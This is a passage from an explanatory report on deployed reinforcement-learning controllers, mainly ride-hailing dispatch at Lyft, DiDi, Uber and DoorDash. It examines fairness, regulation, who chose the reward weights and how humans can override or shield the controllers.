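Lyft instead ran a *switchback* experiment, alternating the two algorithms across each whole region, as the chiller-plant trials alternated controllers. In a simplified version of Lyft's schedule, a random draw decides which algorithm runs in the first hour, the other runs in the second, and so on in pairs. The next week reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each algorithm runs once in every hour of the week, such as Monday at 8am. Analysts again discard the data around each switch.

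One-hour test periods were too short because the dispatch algorithm can move drivers only by giving them trips, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after it started. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, which meant fewer comparisons per week and a longer experiment. It ran the tests in 2021 across all its markets.

| Measure | Change with RL |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
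| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Share of rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | More than $30 million extra a year |

Lyft estimates that its drivers could serve millions more riders a year as a result. It did not publish the baselines for its percentages. If 5 per cent of requests had previously gone unfilled, a 13 per cent fall would bring the figure to about 4.4 per cent. The revenue figure comes from the company's internal models.

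The table has no row for drivers. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers had more opportunity to earn. The extra rides support this claim, but the paper does not report how much the average driver's hourly income changed. Azagirre and colleagues also conclude that the new algorithm improved the entire Pareto front, arguing that years of refinement had left little room for improvement without a better method. One comparison between two algorithms cannot establish this, because the old algorithm may have been below the front to begin with.

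Lyft began the project in early 2020 and introduced the algorithm everywhere in late 2021. An early version made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it overlooked complications of the real service. For example, drivers can receive their next match before finishing a trip, and one car may qualify for several types of ride.

### DiDi's three-part score

DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, put a similar algorithm into full use in one large city outside China in December 2021. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, explain that simply adding the fare to the change in the driver's position value gives engineers no way to adjust the balance between them. It is also hard to find a suitable weight for a penalty measured in other units, such as the distance to the pickup. Their score for a pair is:

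E = p[w₁r* + w₂(γV(s′) − V(s))* − w₃f*]

In this formula, p is the chance the trip will be completed, r is the fare, and f is a penalty, here for pickup distance. The asterisks mean the software has standardised each part. It subtracts a running average, divides by a running measure of spread, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An average fare becomes 0.5, and a fare one standard deviation above average becomes 0.73, whatever the currency.

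The weights change linearly over the day. DiDi used a simulator to search for the values that gave the best result on a chosen measure, such as total driver income. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.76 to 0.19 over the day, while the weight on the driver's next position rose from 0.24 to 0.81. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having seen too few trips early in the day to judge positions well.

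A hypothetical example with that city's weights shows how this changes the ranking. Trip X has a fare one standard deviation above average and an average position gain for the driver. Trip Y has an average fare and a position gain one standard deviation above average. Both trips have an average pickup distance and are certain to be completed.

| Time of day | Trip X | Trip Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.57 | 0.45 |
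| End | 0.27 | 0.41 |

In the same city, the weight on pickup distance rose from 0.22 to 0.55 because riders often cancelled. In another city, the search set the weight at 0.004 or less all day. Distance could still affect matches there through the chance that a trip would be completed, but the weight gave almost no protection to riders willing to wait a long time.

DiDi tested a limited version of the algorithm in five cities for two weeks, alternating it every three hours with a conventional algorithm that ignored the future. The completion rate is the share of requests that end in a finished trip, and the answer rate is the share that a driver accepts.

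| City | Population | Requests in test | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| II | High | 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
| IV | Medium | 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | Low | 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | Low | 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |

The paper's headline result is a 1.3 per cent rise in total driver income. This average weights each city by its number of requests, and the two largest cities account for 86 per cent of them. Weighting all cities equally gives a rise of 0.6 per cent. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that choosing the nearest driver already works well in small cities, where drivers and riders are sparse. Their table gives no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the losses in small cities.

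Lyft's finding that conditions take two to three hours to settle suggests that DiDi's three-hour periods were too short to show the full effect. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of test usually underestimates long-term effects. After the full launch, they compared the city with 36 others still using the conventional method and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 per cent. But that figure covers an undisclosed mixture of measures over a short period, so it cannot show how much drivers gained.

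One feature meant to limit cancellations never went live. It would have excluded matches whose trips were too unlikely to go ahead, adjusting the cutoff minute by minute. The feature needed city-wide results that DiDi's systems had no simple way to supply.

Uber, the largest American platform, has since adopted the approach on a bigger scale. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes using a value function in more than 400 cities. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose 0.52 per cent, or about a dollar for a driver who earns $200 a day, and rider cancellations fell 2.2 per cent.

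### What the totals leave out

All three companies built their value functions around the earnings or productivity of their drivers as a whole. A total, like a mean waiting time, can hide large differences between people. If one set of matches gives two drivers $100 each and another gives them $150 and $55, a system that maximizes total earnings will choose the second.

Lyft's controller cannot even out differences in drivers' earnings because its description of a driver includes location, time, vehicle and local demand, but not what the driver has earned so far. A driver who has made $20 since the morning and one who has made $120 get the same score for the same trip from the same corner.

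Riders going to outlying areas may also do worse. Suppose the only free driver is in a district worth $30, and two riders each offer $12. One wants to go to a place worth $35, which scores 17, and the other to a suburb worth $10, which scores −8. The first rider gets the car. Unless another rule applies, the second may get no car even if the first cancels, because a negative score would lower the batch's total. Uber describes this effect as a goal, saying its system learns which trips lead to "dead-end locations" and steers matches away from low-value places.

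The effect on riders who want to leave such a place is mixed. A driver already there gives up little by leaving, so the algorithm scores a trip back to the centre highly. But it will have sent fewer drivers to the area in the first place. None of the three companies breaks down its results by neighbourhood, so unanswered requests could have risen in some suburbs even though they fell by 13 per cent across Lyft's markets.

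The reward does not directly penalize drivers' waiting time. An idle driver earns zero, so waiting counts only as a lost chance to collect a fare. If ten drivers are free and only six riders want trips, four drivers must wait, and the total reward is the same whether drivers take turns waiting or the same four wait all evening. The rewards also omit what drivers spend on fuel and wear. *Learn to Earn* (Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi, 2020) subtracts these costs in a research model, including the cost of driving empty to a busier area.

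*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a controller deployed at DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, that adjusts the weight given to fast delivery. Its reward falls as the customer's total delivery time and the courier's time beyond a direct trip increase. Every 20 seconds or so, the policy raises or lowers each store's weight on fast delivery by up to 20 per cent, and a conventional optimiser then assigns the couriers. A lower weight makes the optimiser more likely to give one courier several orders.

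In a two-week switchback experiment across about 4,000 regions, couriers' waits at restaurants fell by 0.9 seconds from an average of 277 seconds, and the share of orders delivered in batches rose by half a percentage point. Deliveries did not become measurably slower. However, the reward counts only the time couriers wait after accepting an order, which excludes the time they spend waiting for one.

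### Fairness for both sides

Several researchers have proposed adding *two-sided fairness*, meaning fairness to both riders and drivers, to the match scores. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) proposes a score bonus for drivers whose past income is below average, proportional to the shortfall and the value of the trip, and an equivalent penalty for drivers above average. A variant omits the penalty.

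Equal incomes would be unfair to drivers who work longer hours. *Uber Stable* (2024) describes a 2019 proposal by Sühr and others that aims to make income proportional to the time a driver is active, over a long period rather than in every batch. Riders wait longer as a result, and the proposal spreads the extra waiting fairly among them. Chaudhari and colleagues use a narrower standard, under which drivers in the same place at the same time should have no reason to envy each other's future earnings. This allows large differences in earnings between drivers who start in different places.

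Dispatch can be made fairer to drivers without worsening service for riders. In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) found that an objective based on driver fairness served more riders than leading alternatives, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. They also propose redistributing income without changing the matches. Each driver keeps a fixed fraction of their income and pays the rest into a shared pool for redistribution. Letting drivers keep a higher fraction preserves more of their incentive to work but does less to even out good and bad days.

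Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, combine fairness to riders with drivers' preferences about where they work. The reward for an order is:

r = −(1 − α)W − αF

W is the rider's wait, and F is the average squared gap between waits in that area and a benchmark wait. The weight α sets how much fairness counts. The total penalty for sending drivers to areas they avoid must stay below a threshold, and this penalty grows with the distance from the nearest area they like.

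HCRide was tested on records of 1.07 million trips in Shenzhen and 214,000 in New York. The table compares it with a conventional method that minimises the total wait in each batch.

| Reduction in | Shenzhen | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Unfairness between areas | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Unfairness within areas | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Trips to areas the driver avoids | 19.5% | 24.4% |

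Waits also became shorter, but some of the improvement comes from planning ahead, which the conventional method does not do. To measure how fairness itself affects waits, the researchers would have to run the same algorithm with α set to zero, and they report no such test. HCRide's waits in Shenzhen were 1.8 per cent shorter than those of the RL method they treat as the best competitor, but only about 1 per cent shorter than those of another method in the same table.

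The benchmark also allows longer waits in areas with more passengers for each driver who likes to work there. Where that ratio is twice as high, the "fair" wait is twice as long, so an outlying neighbourhood that drivers avoid can be badly served and still meet the standard.

HCRide infers each driver's preferences from where they have worked before. Those records partly reflect where earlier software sent drivers, so a driver who often had to go to the airport may appear to prefer it. The study does not report what drivers earned.

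The evidence for these ideas is much weaker than for the platforms' own algorithms. HCRide, *Learn to Earn* and the method in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020), which has separate settings for income equality and revenue, all rely on historical trip data. Such data cannot show how people would respond to a new policy. In HCRide's tests, drivers always accept the trips they are assigned. A real driver with a high income might log off after noticing that the best trips now go to others.

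### The case for shorter pickups

Platforms reply that better matching helps everyone, so fairness is less of a concern. If each trip takes 15 minutes, a driver can complete three an hour when pickups take five minutes, but only two when pickups take 15. Longer pickups also leave fewer drivers free at any moment, so the nearest one is further away and the next pickup takes longer still. Economists call this spiral a "wild goose chase". An algorithm that prevents it gives riders shorter waits and drivers more paid trips in the same hours. Sébastien Martin, a co-author of the Lyft paper, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the improvement comes from drivers being "better utilized".

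This argument is convincing when drivers are scarce, as they were when Lyft ran its experiment during the recovery from the pandemic, but weaker when they are plentiful. If ten drivers already serve all 20 requests that arrive each hour, shorter pickups cannot give them more trips. Riders still benefit and drivers burn less fuel, but the time drivers save becomes unpaid waiting. Higher earnings may also attract more drivers, who then share the same requests.

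DiDi's drivers in City I earned 2 per cent more in total, but a large minority of them could still have earned less, so the gain does not resolve the complaint about distribution.

### Who can refuse, switch off or regulate

Unlike the equipment in a chiller plant, which carries out every command it receives, a driver can decline a trip. But Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch, where both authors work, that they had accepted unsafe rides because they feared lower ratings and losing their accounts. Declining may also affect future matches. DiDi multiplies each match's score by the predicted chance that the trip will be completed, so if its model has learned that drivers tend to refuse trips from a certain area, matches with riders there will score lower.

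The company has much more control. Lyft turned its algorithm on and off for a month during the experiment. Uber checks its value estimates against what drivers later earned, and if the estimates become less accurate, the matching system automatically uses them less often. At DoorDash, setting the policy's multiplier to 1 restores the old fixed weight, and the optimiser enforces its usual constraints whatever the policy chooses. Wu and colleagues recommend that companies also monitor couriers' workloads and decide in advance when to return to the old system.

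Courts and regulators have so far acted mainly on decisions about access to work. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers between 2018 and 2022 without proper warning or human review. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

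The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further, covering software that assigns work as well as software that suspends people. Workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as the European Commission explains in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and companies must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems.

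Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

The rules will be hard to apply to matching. Nobody can review each match when the software makes a new batch every two seconds, and a single poor trip may not count as a significant decision. A driver who gets poor trips for months has a better case, but would need records of other drivers' trips to prove it. Consultation is also difficult because the values Lyft's algorithm learns change continually. National authorities may have to decide whether a company must consult only when it changes the objective or also when what the algorithm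 learns redirects drivers.

Pay rules could affect dispatch more than disclosure does. The directive presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. A company that had to pay for waiting time would have a financial reason to include it in the reward, or to let fewer drivers log on at once, which would reduce unpaid waiting by keeping some people from working at all.

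A global treaty also covers pay and algorithmic management. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted it on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first treaty to set binding standards for gig work. It binds only countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) notes, and lets them decide how to carry it out.

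## How the weights and limits were chosen

Contesting a controller's objective requires knowing who chose the numbers in it and how. The table compares ten controllers, and its last column lists the groups that gain or lose from the result but, judging by what the designers have published, had no part in choosing the numbers. The Manchester row describes the simulated comparison of 30 rewards because VivaCity's articles about its live signals give no formula.

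| Controller | In the reward or score | Limits | Who chose the numbers, and how | Groups with no recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester signals | Speed, queues, waits or delay, for vehicles and pedestrians | Minimum greens, clearance times, order of stages | Researchers, by comparing mean waits in simulation | Drivers, pedestrians |
| I-24 speed limits | Low limits in congestion, gradual steps between signs, traffic speed | 10 mph step, local maximums, match to traffic | Researchers searched for the weights; limits came from a federal manual, the state and its traffic centre | Drivers |
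| Google cooling | Energy | Safety limits such as temperature | Operators set the limits | Neighbours who share the water |
| Meta cooling | Energy or water, with conditions on server temperature | Ranges for air temperature and humidity | Meta, by an unpublished method | Neighbours who share the water |
| Two chiller plants | Energy | 83 limits on actions and readings | Developers, Trane and facility managers, in discussions | Students, shopkeepers, residents, patients |
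| Dübendorf office | Cooling energy, squared temperature deviation | None on temperature | Researchers, following earlier studies | Occupants |
| Grenoble rooms | Comfort, change in energy use | Range of settings | Designers, with weights that shift when energy use is high | Occupants |
| Lyft dispatch | Fares and expected later earnings | One rider per driver in each batch | The company, with live tests | Drivers, riders |
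| DiDi dispatch | Fare, driver's next position, pickup distance | One rider per driver in each batch | The company, by a search in a simulator and live tests | Drivers, riders |
| DoorDash dispatch | Delivery time, couriers' extra time | The optimiser's usual constraints | The company, from the policy's mix of actions and live tests | Couriers, restaurants, customers |

In every row, people who built, bought or ran the system chose the weights and limits. Operators and facility managers sometimes spoke for the people affected, but nobody seems to have asked a pedestrian, a tenant or a courier what a minute of waiting was worth.

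### Where the numbers came from

The I-24 team and DiDi both searched for weights by computer. At DiDi, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. They had to find only four weights, those on the fare and the pickup penalty at the start and end of the day. They set the weight on the driver's next position to 1 minus the weight on the fare.

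DiDi's weights are outside the learned part of the system. Rawat notes that RL supplies only the estimated value of a driver's position, and a conventional matching algorithm does the rest. DiDi could therefore change how much that value counts without retraining anything. The I-24 weights are part of the reward, so changing them means training a new policy.

DoorDash's policy adjusts the weight its dispatch system gives to fast delivery, and the policy's own reward has two more weights, α on total delivery time and β on the courier's time beyond a direct trip. Wu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 because the trained policy then used a balanced mix of its five settings, without leaning too far towards either speed or batching. That reason is unrelated to what couriers' time is worth compared with customers'. They do not give β, but if the two weights add up to 1, a second lost before a courier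 accepts an order lowers the reward by 0.9, and a second lost afterwards lowers it by 1 because it counts in both terms.

In the live test, the time from acceptance to delivery fell by 1.3 seconds, and total delivery time rose by 1.0 second, which could be chance. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and assuming direct trips were the same length, those averages make the policy slightly worse than the old system by the policy's own reward. DoorDash still counted the test as a success because batching and couriers' time improved.

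The chiller team got most of its limits by talking to Trane and the facility managers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that unstated safety limits are common in real systems. The I-24 team took its 10 mph rule from a federal manual, so a public body had already made that judgement, and drivers who disagree can look the rule up.

A service target is also easy to understand. The conventional lift controller that Glad and colleagues designed gives waiting more weight when the mean wait exceeds 25 seconds. None of the ten controllers in the table adjusts its weights to meet a target like this.

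Lyft, DiDi and DoorDash used live tests to decide whether to keep using a finished algorithm. Such a test shows the algorithm's actual effect on the measures a company tracks. If the company doesn't track drivers' hourly pay, that pay can fall without affecting the decision.

### The judgement moves into the metric

Whoever chooses the score that a computer search uses to rank candidate weights decides which outcomes count, so the search is not neutral even though nobody picks the winning weights by hand. Ranking the 30 Manchester rewards by drivers' waits at peak demand would have selected the one that left pedestrians waiting 14 minutes. In the DiDi test city with the fewest requests, RL raised drivers' total income slightly but lowered the completion rate, so whether a manager kept the algorithm would depend on which of the two measures they used.

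Zhang and colleagues write that their search for the I-24 weights improved performance, but they do not say how they measured it. In their tests, they measured speed variation and queue length, and counted a stretch of road as queued only if traffic there averaged below 35 mph. A sign that slowed drivers from 70 to 40 mph on a clear road would have delayed them without adding to the queue. If the researchers also used these measures in the search, they chose the weights without accounting for that delay.

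Some weights do not express a value judgement. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) distinguish terms that measure outcomes from *shaping* terms, which reward behaviour that is expected to lead to good outcomes. Two of the three I-24 terms are shaping terms by this definition, because they score what a sign displays rather than what happens to drivers. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms, provided the designers define the true objective separately. In that case the metric is the true objective, so it matters even more who chose it.

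Changing the weights can also have little effect on the results. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, reports hardly any difference between distance weights that spanned three orders of magnitude, as long as the reward did not also penalise effort. When it did, too large a weight on effort made the policy fail the task. Weights therefore matter most when the reward terms conflict, as terms that represent different groups of people often do.

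Setting limits instead of weights may be an improvement even if it still requires judgement, because anyone can object to a 14-minute wait at a crossing, while few people can tell what a weight of 0.3 on a safety term will do.

Specialists also struggle to choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 RL practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that the reward matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw only the total reward for each clip. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and policies trained with their final choices landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward's ranking of the clips agreed with the expert's. They made about 44 adjustments on average, and their policies succeeded 63 per cent of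 the time.

With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The score also reflected the preferences of one expert, who was one of the researchers. It helped practitioners match those preferences but could not show whose preferences the reward should match. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) likewise studied practitioners who chose a reward on behalf of another stakeholder.

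Knox and colleagues show how to express weights in a form that people can dispute. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars and could compare the total reward for simple journeys in nine of them. In seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. Suppose arriving is worth 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −10. Over ten trips, a car that crashes nine times earns 100 − 90 = 10, so the reward favours driving. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one was for a racing game, where that standard doesn't apply. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

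People can object to a number of kilometres per crash without understanding the weights. Similarly, Gu and Han could dispute the benefits on I-24 by examining journey times, without analysing the reward. But people can contest a metric only if the designers publish it, and an objection changes nothing unless somebody outside the team has the power to act on it.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

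Better weights cannot fix every problem with a weighted sum. For example, a crossing might have three possible policies, each with a cost to drivers and a cost to pedestrians. Policy A has costs (0, 10), B has (10, 0) and C has (6, 6). Switching between any two makes one of the groups worse off, so all three are on the Pareto front.

If drivers' costs have weight w and pedestrians' costs have weight 1 − w, the totals are 10(1 − w) for A, 10w for B and 6 for C.

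| Weight on drivers | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | A |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | A |

C could win only if the totals for A and B were both above 6. Those two totals always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or less. The result is the same if the weights don't add up to 1, because that scales all three totals equally.

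Other rules do select C. It has the lowest cost for the worse-off group (6 compared with 10) and the lowest sum of squared costs (72 compared with 100). It is also the only policy that keeps both groups' costs below 7.

Whether C is a good choice depends on whether each person's costs average out over time. Alternating A and B daily would give each group an average cost of 5, which is lower than either group's cost under C. A commuter who uses the crossing every day might prefer that. But a pedestrian who crosses once, on the way to a hospital appointment, could face the full cost of 10, and alternating would be unacceptable if a cost above 7 were dangerous.

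The I-24 and Dübendorf rewards are both weighted sums, so their designers could have missed compromises like C. Neither team has published a Pareto front that would show whether they did.

### Leaving the choice until after training

*Multi-objective RL* keeps a separate score for each objective during training. It produces a set of policies, or one policy that takes the desired weights as an input, and people then choose among the results. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is useful because the preferred trade-off is hard to predict and can change. For example, a robot might move quickly while it has plenty of energy and more efficiently when energy runs low.

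Changing the weights does not always produce a compromise between objectives. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) tested a simulated truck driver at 500 evenly spaced settings of the weights and found a trade-off between energy cost and driver cost. On an empty road, the intermediate policies disappeared, and the remaining ones clustered around the lowest energy use.

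None of the designers of the ten controllers describes using multi-objective RL. Zhang and colleagues considered it for I-24 but chose a weighted sum, citing the small number of successful real-world applications.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has since deployed a limited form of it. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the site's home feed, which ranks images by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. For each request, the controller picks one of 49 combinations of two weights, one on saving an image and one on viewing related images. It predicts each combination's effect on saves and related views separately. Staff set how much related views count relative to saves with a number α, from 0 to 1, which they can change without retraining.

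The team tried 25 values of α on a week of records from requests that had received random weights. Company stakeholders could choose from the values on the resulting Pareto front. Three values then went through a two-week live test.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
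| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions put the three settings in the right order, so the front is useful for choosing between them. Zhou and colleagues report correlations above 0.98 between predicted and live results, but three points can correlate almost perfectly even when the predictions are too high. With α = 0.24, related views rose by only a quarter of the predicted amount. The predictions were worse when the team gave different groups of users different settings. For the least active users, a "balanced" setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.1 per cent, but saves fell by 1.4 per cent.

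Pinterest's controller is also much simpler than one for a motorway or a chiller plant, because it optimizes only the immediate response to each request. It still combines its two predictions in a weighted sum, so it could miss a policy like C. The people choosing α work for Pinterest, and both objectives measure engagement, so neither represents a user who wants to spend less time on the site.

Policies with similar scores on a front can also behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes a test environment where, for example, one policy on the front always goes left and a neighbouring one always goes right. The researchers designed the environment this way, so it does not show how common the problem is. But two signal policies could have the same mean wait even if one served pedestrians regularly and the other left a few waiting several minutes.

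### Is a single number enough?

The choice between one score and several is also part of a wider debate about intelligence. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise a *scalar* reward, meaning a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), quote Silver and colleagues' view that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions usually do not generalise.

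Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, because a list of rewards can contain just one. They cite the limit of weighted sums and add that a scalar cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority. They also argue that if people's priorities change, an agent that has learned about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately, while one trained on a single total has no basis for adapting.

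The crossing example supports them only in part. The cost to the worse-off group is also a single number, and minimising it selects C. But if costs build up over a day, nobody knows until the day ends which group's total will be larger. A designer could let the policy observe the running totals and apply one penalty at the end, but the late feedback would make training harder. A scalar can therefore handle this case in principle, though not as a weighted sum of the two costs.

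Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument, which matters more for deployed controllers. Engineers are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the system once it is running. Other people therefore have to choose the trade-off, and they need to see the options.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. If people dislike the trade-off, they select another policy from those already computed. If the system's predictions were wrong, it trains further. If people discover a missing objective, the designers change the system itself. For example, a company would need to redesign its cooling controller if it wanted the controller to start accounting for water use.

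### Recording the choice and sharing it

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that for many systems the choice of what to optimise "amounts to a political decision", and they propose recording that choice in a Reward Report. The report identifies the stakeholders, explains how the designers scaled the terms of the reward, and states whether users can contest a decision. It also lists any metrics the designers used for tuning but left out of the reward, so a report on the I-24 system would have to include the measure used in the I-24 search.

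*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommends that designers and regulators use reward reports before a system goes live. Designers would update the reports after deployment, either on a schedule or when something triggers a review, such as a request from a stakeholder group with the power to demand an audit.

Gilbert and colleagues provide example Reward Reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. None of the published accounts of the ten controllers includes a Reward Report, although the I-24 and DoorDash papers contain much of the same information. A report would make DoorDash's choice of α easier to challenge, but it would not give couriers any power to change it.

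*Participatory weighting* would involve the affected people directly. Designers could ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a shorter average wait and a shorter maximum wait, and calculate weights that fit their answers. The designers would need a rule for combining different people's answers. Social choice theory studies such rules, and the crossing example shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

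Suppose 60 drivers and 40 pedestrians use the crossing, and each person cares only about their own group's cost. Averaging their preferred weights gives 0.6 for drivers and 0.4 for pedestrians, which selects A, the drivers' favourite. A majority vote also selects A. No mix of drivers and pedestrians would make averaging select C, because averaging the weights still produces a weighted sum of the two costs. But if each person approves every policy that costs them 7 or less, C gets 100 votes, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

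None of the ten deployments is reported to have used either approach. In the lunar-lander and Pinterest studies, RL practitioners and company staff chose the trade-off. Occupants in Grenoble answered surveys about their comfort, but the researchers used the answers to evaluate the controller, not to set its weights. Dispatch may provide an earlier test than buildings or roads because the EU's platform work rules require consultation.

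## Who could overrule the controllers, and what failed

People who had no say in a controller's objective depend on a person or code being able to overrule it. Engineers can set limits before the controller starts, and code can check each action as it arrives. A person can switch to the *fallback controller*, the conventional program that runs the equipment when the learned controller is off. A person may then have to approve restarting the learned controller.

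### Four levels of override

| Controller | Limits fixed in advance | Automatic check on each action | Person who can take over | Person who must approve a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester signals, as simulated | Minimum greens, clearance times, stage order | Signal controller | Not described, even for the live junctions | Not described |
| I-24 speed limits | 10 mph step, local maximums | Mask, three guards, sign software | Operators can lower a maximum; no off switch described | Not described |
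| Google cooling | Operators' safety limits | In the cloud and at the site | Operators, at any time | Not described |
| Meta cooling | Air temperature and humidity | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Two chiller plants | 83 limits | BCOOLER's filter, then the building's own system | Developers or Trane | Trane, after a manual exit |
| Grenoble rooms | Range of settings | Connecting software | Occupants, for up to 15 minutes | Nobody |
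| Lyft dispatch | One rider per driver in each batch | Matching software | Company staff; drivers can decline a trip | Not described |
| DoorDash dispatch | Size of each weight change | Conventional optimiser | Company staff | Not described |

Only the chiller plants had a published rule about who could restart the learned controller. In Grenoble, CIRLEM resumed control automatically at its next step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls an override *latched* if the backup keeps control until a set condition is met, and *unlatched* if control returns as soon as the system is safe again. Trane's switch was latched after a manual exit. The I-24 guards are unlatched, because the policy proposes a new limit 30 seconds after each correction.

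An unlatched override uses the learned controller more, but control may keep switching between it and the safety controller. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, warn that frequent switching can cause unwanted behaviour and worse performance. They propose retraining the policy on the corrections so that it needs fewer of them.

Only the I-24 team has published how often its checks changed the controller's output. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report work out to roughly 5.3 million corrections across the 34 million decisions of the first six months. More than four-fifths lowered the speed limit on a sign to the local maximum. About 750,000 matched the limit to the speed of traffic, and about 200,000 removed a single high limit between two lower ones.

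None of the published accounts gives the number of times a person took over from the controller. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each safety limit separately as well as in total. Counting takeovers the same way, with the reason for each, would show whether operators use their authority to overrule the controller.

### Pairing a learned controller with a simpler one

Engineers can rarely prove what a neural network will do in every situation, but they can often analyse a simple controller and a rule for when to use it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this separating *capability* from *authority*. The learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while a monitor finds that the conditions for safe operation still hold.

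The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car is *d* metres away and can brake at *a* m/s², it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and is 25 metres away, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. At 22 m/s, no override can stop the car before it hits the wall.

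*Shielding* deals with this by preventing actions that could make a safety violation unavoidable later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a simplified model of the controller's surroundings and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm identifies the dangerous actions by treating safety as a game against those surroundings. The shield either removes these actions before the policy chooses or replaces a dangerous choice afterwards. Suppose no pedestrian may wait more than 90 seconds at a crossing, and changing the lights takes 10 seconds. The shield would stop the policy from extending the green for traffic once a pedestrian has waited 80 seconds. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model allows for everything the real surroundings can do.

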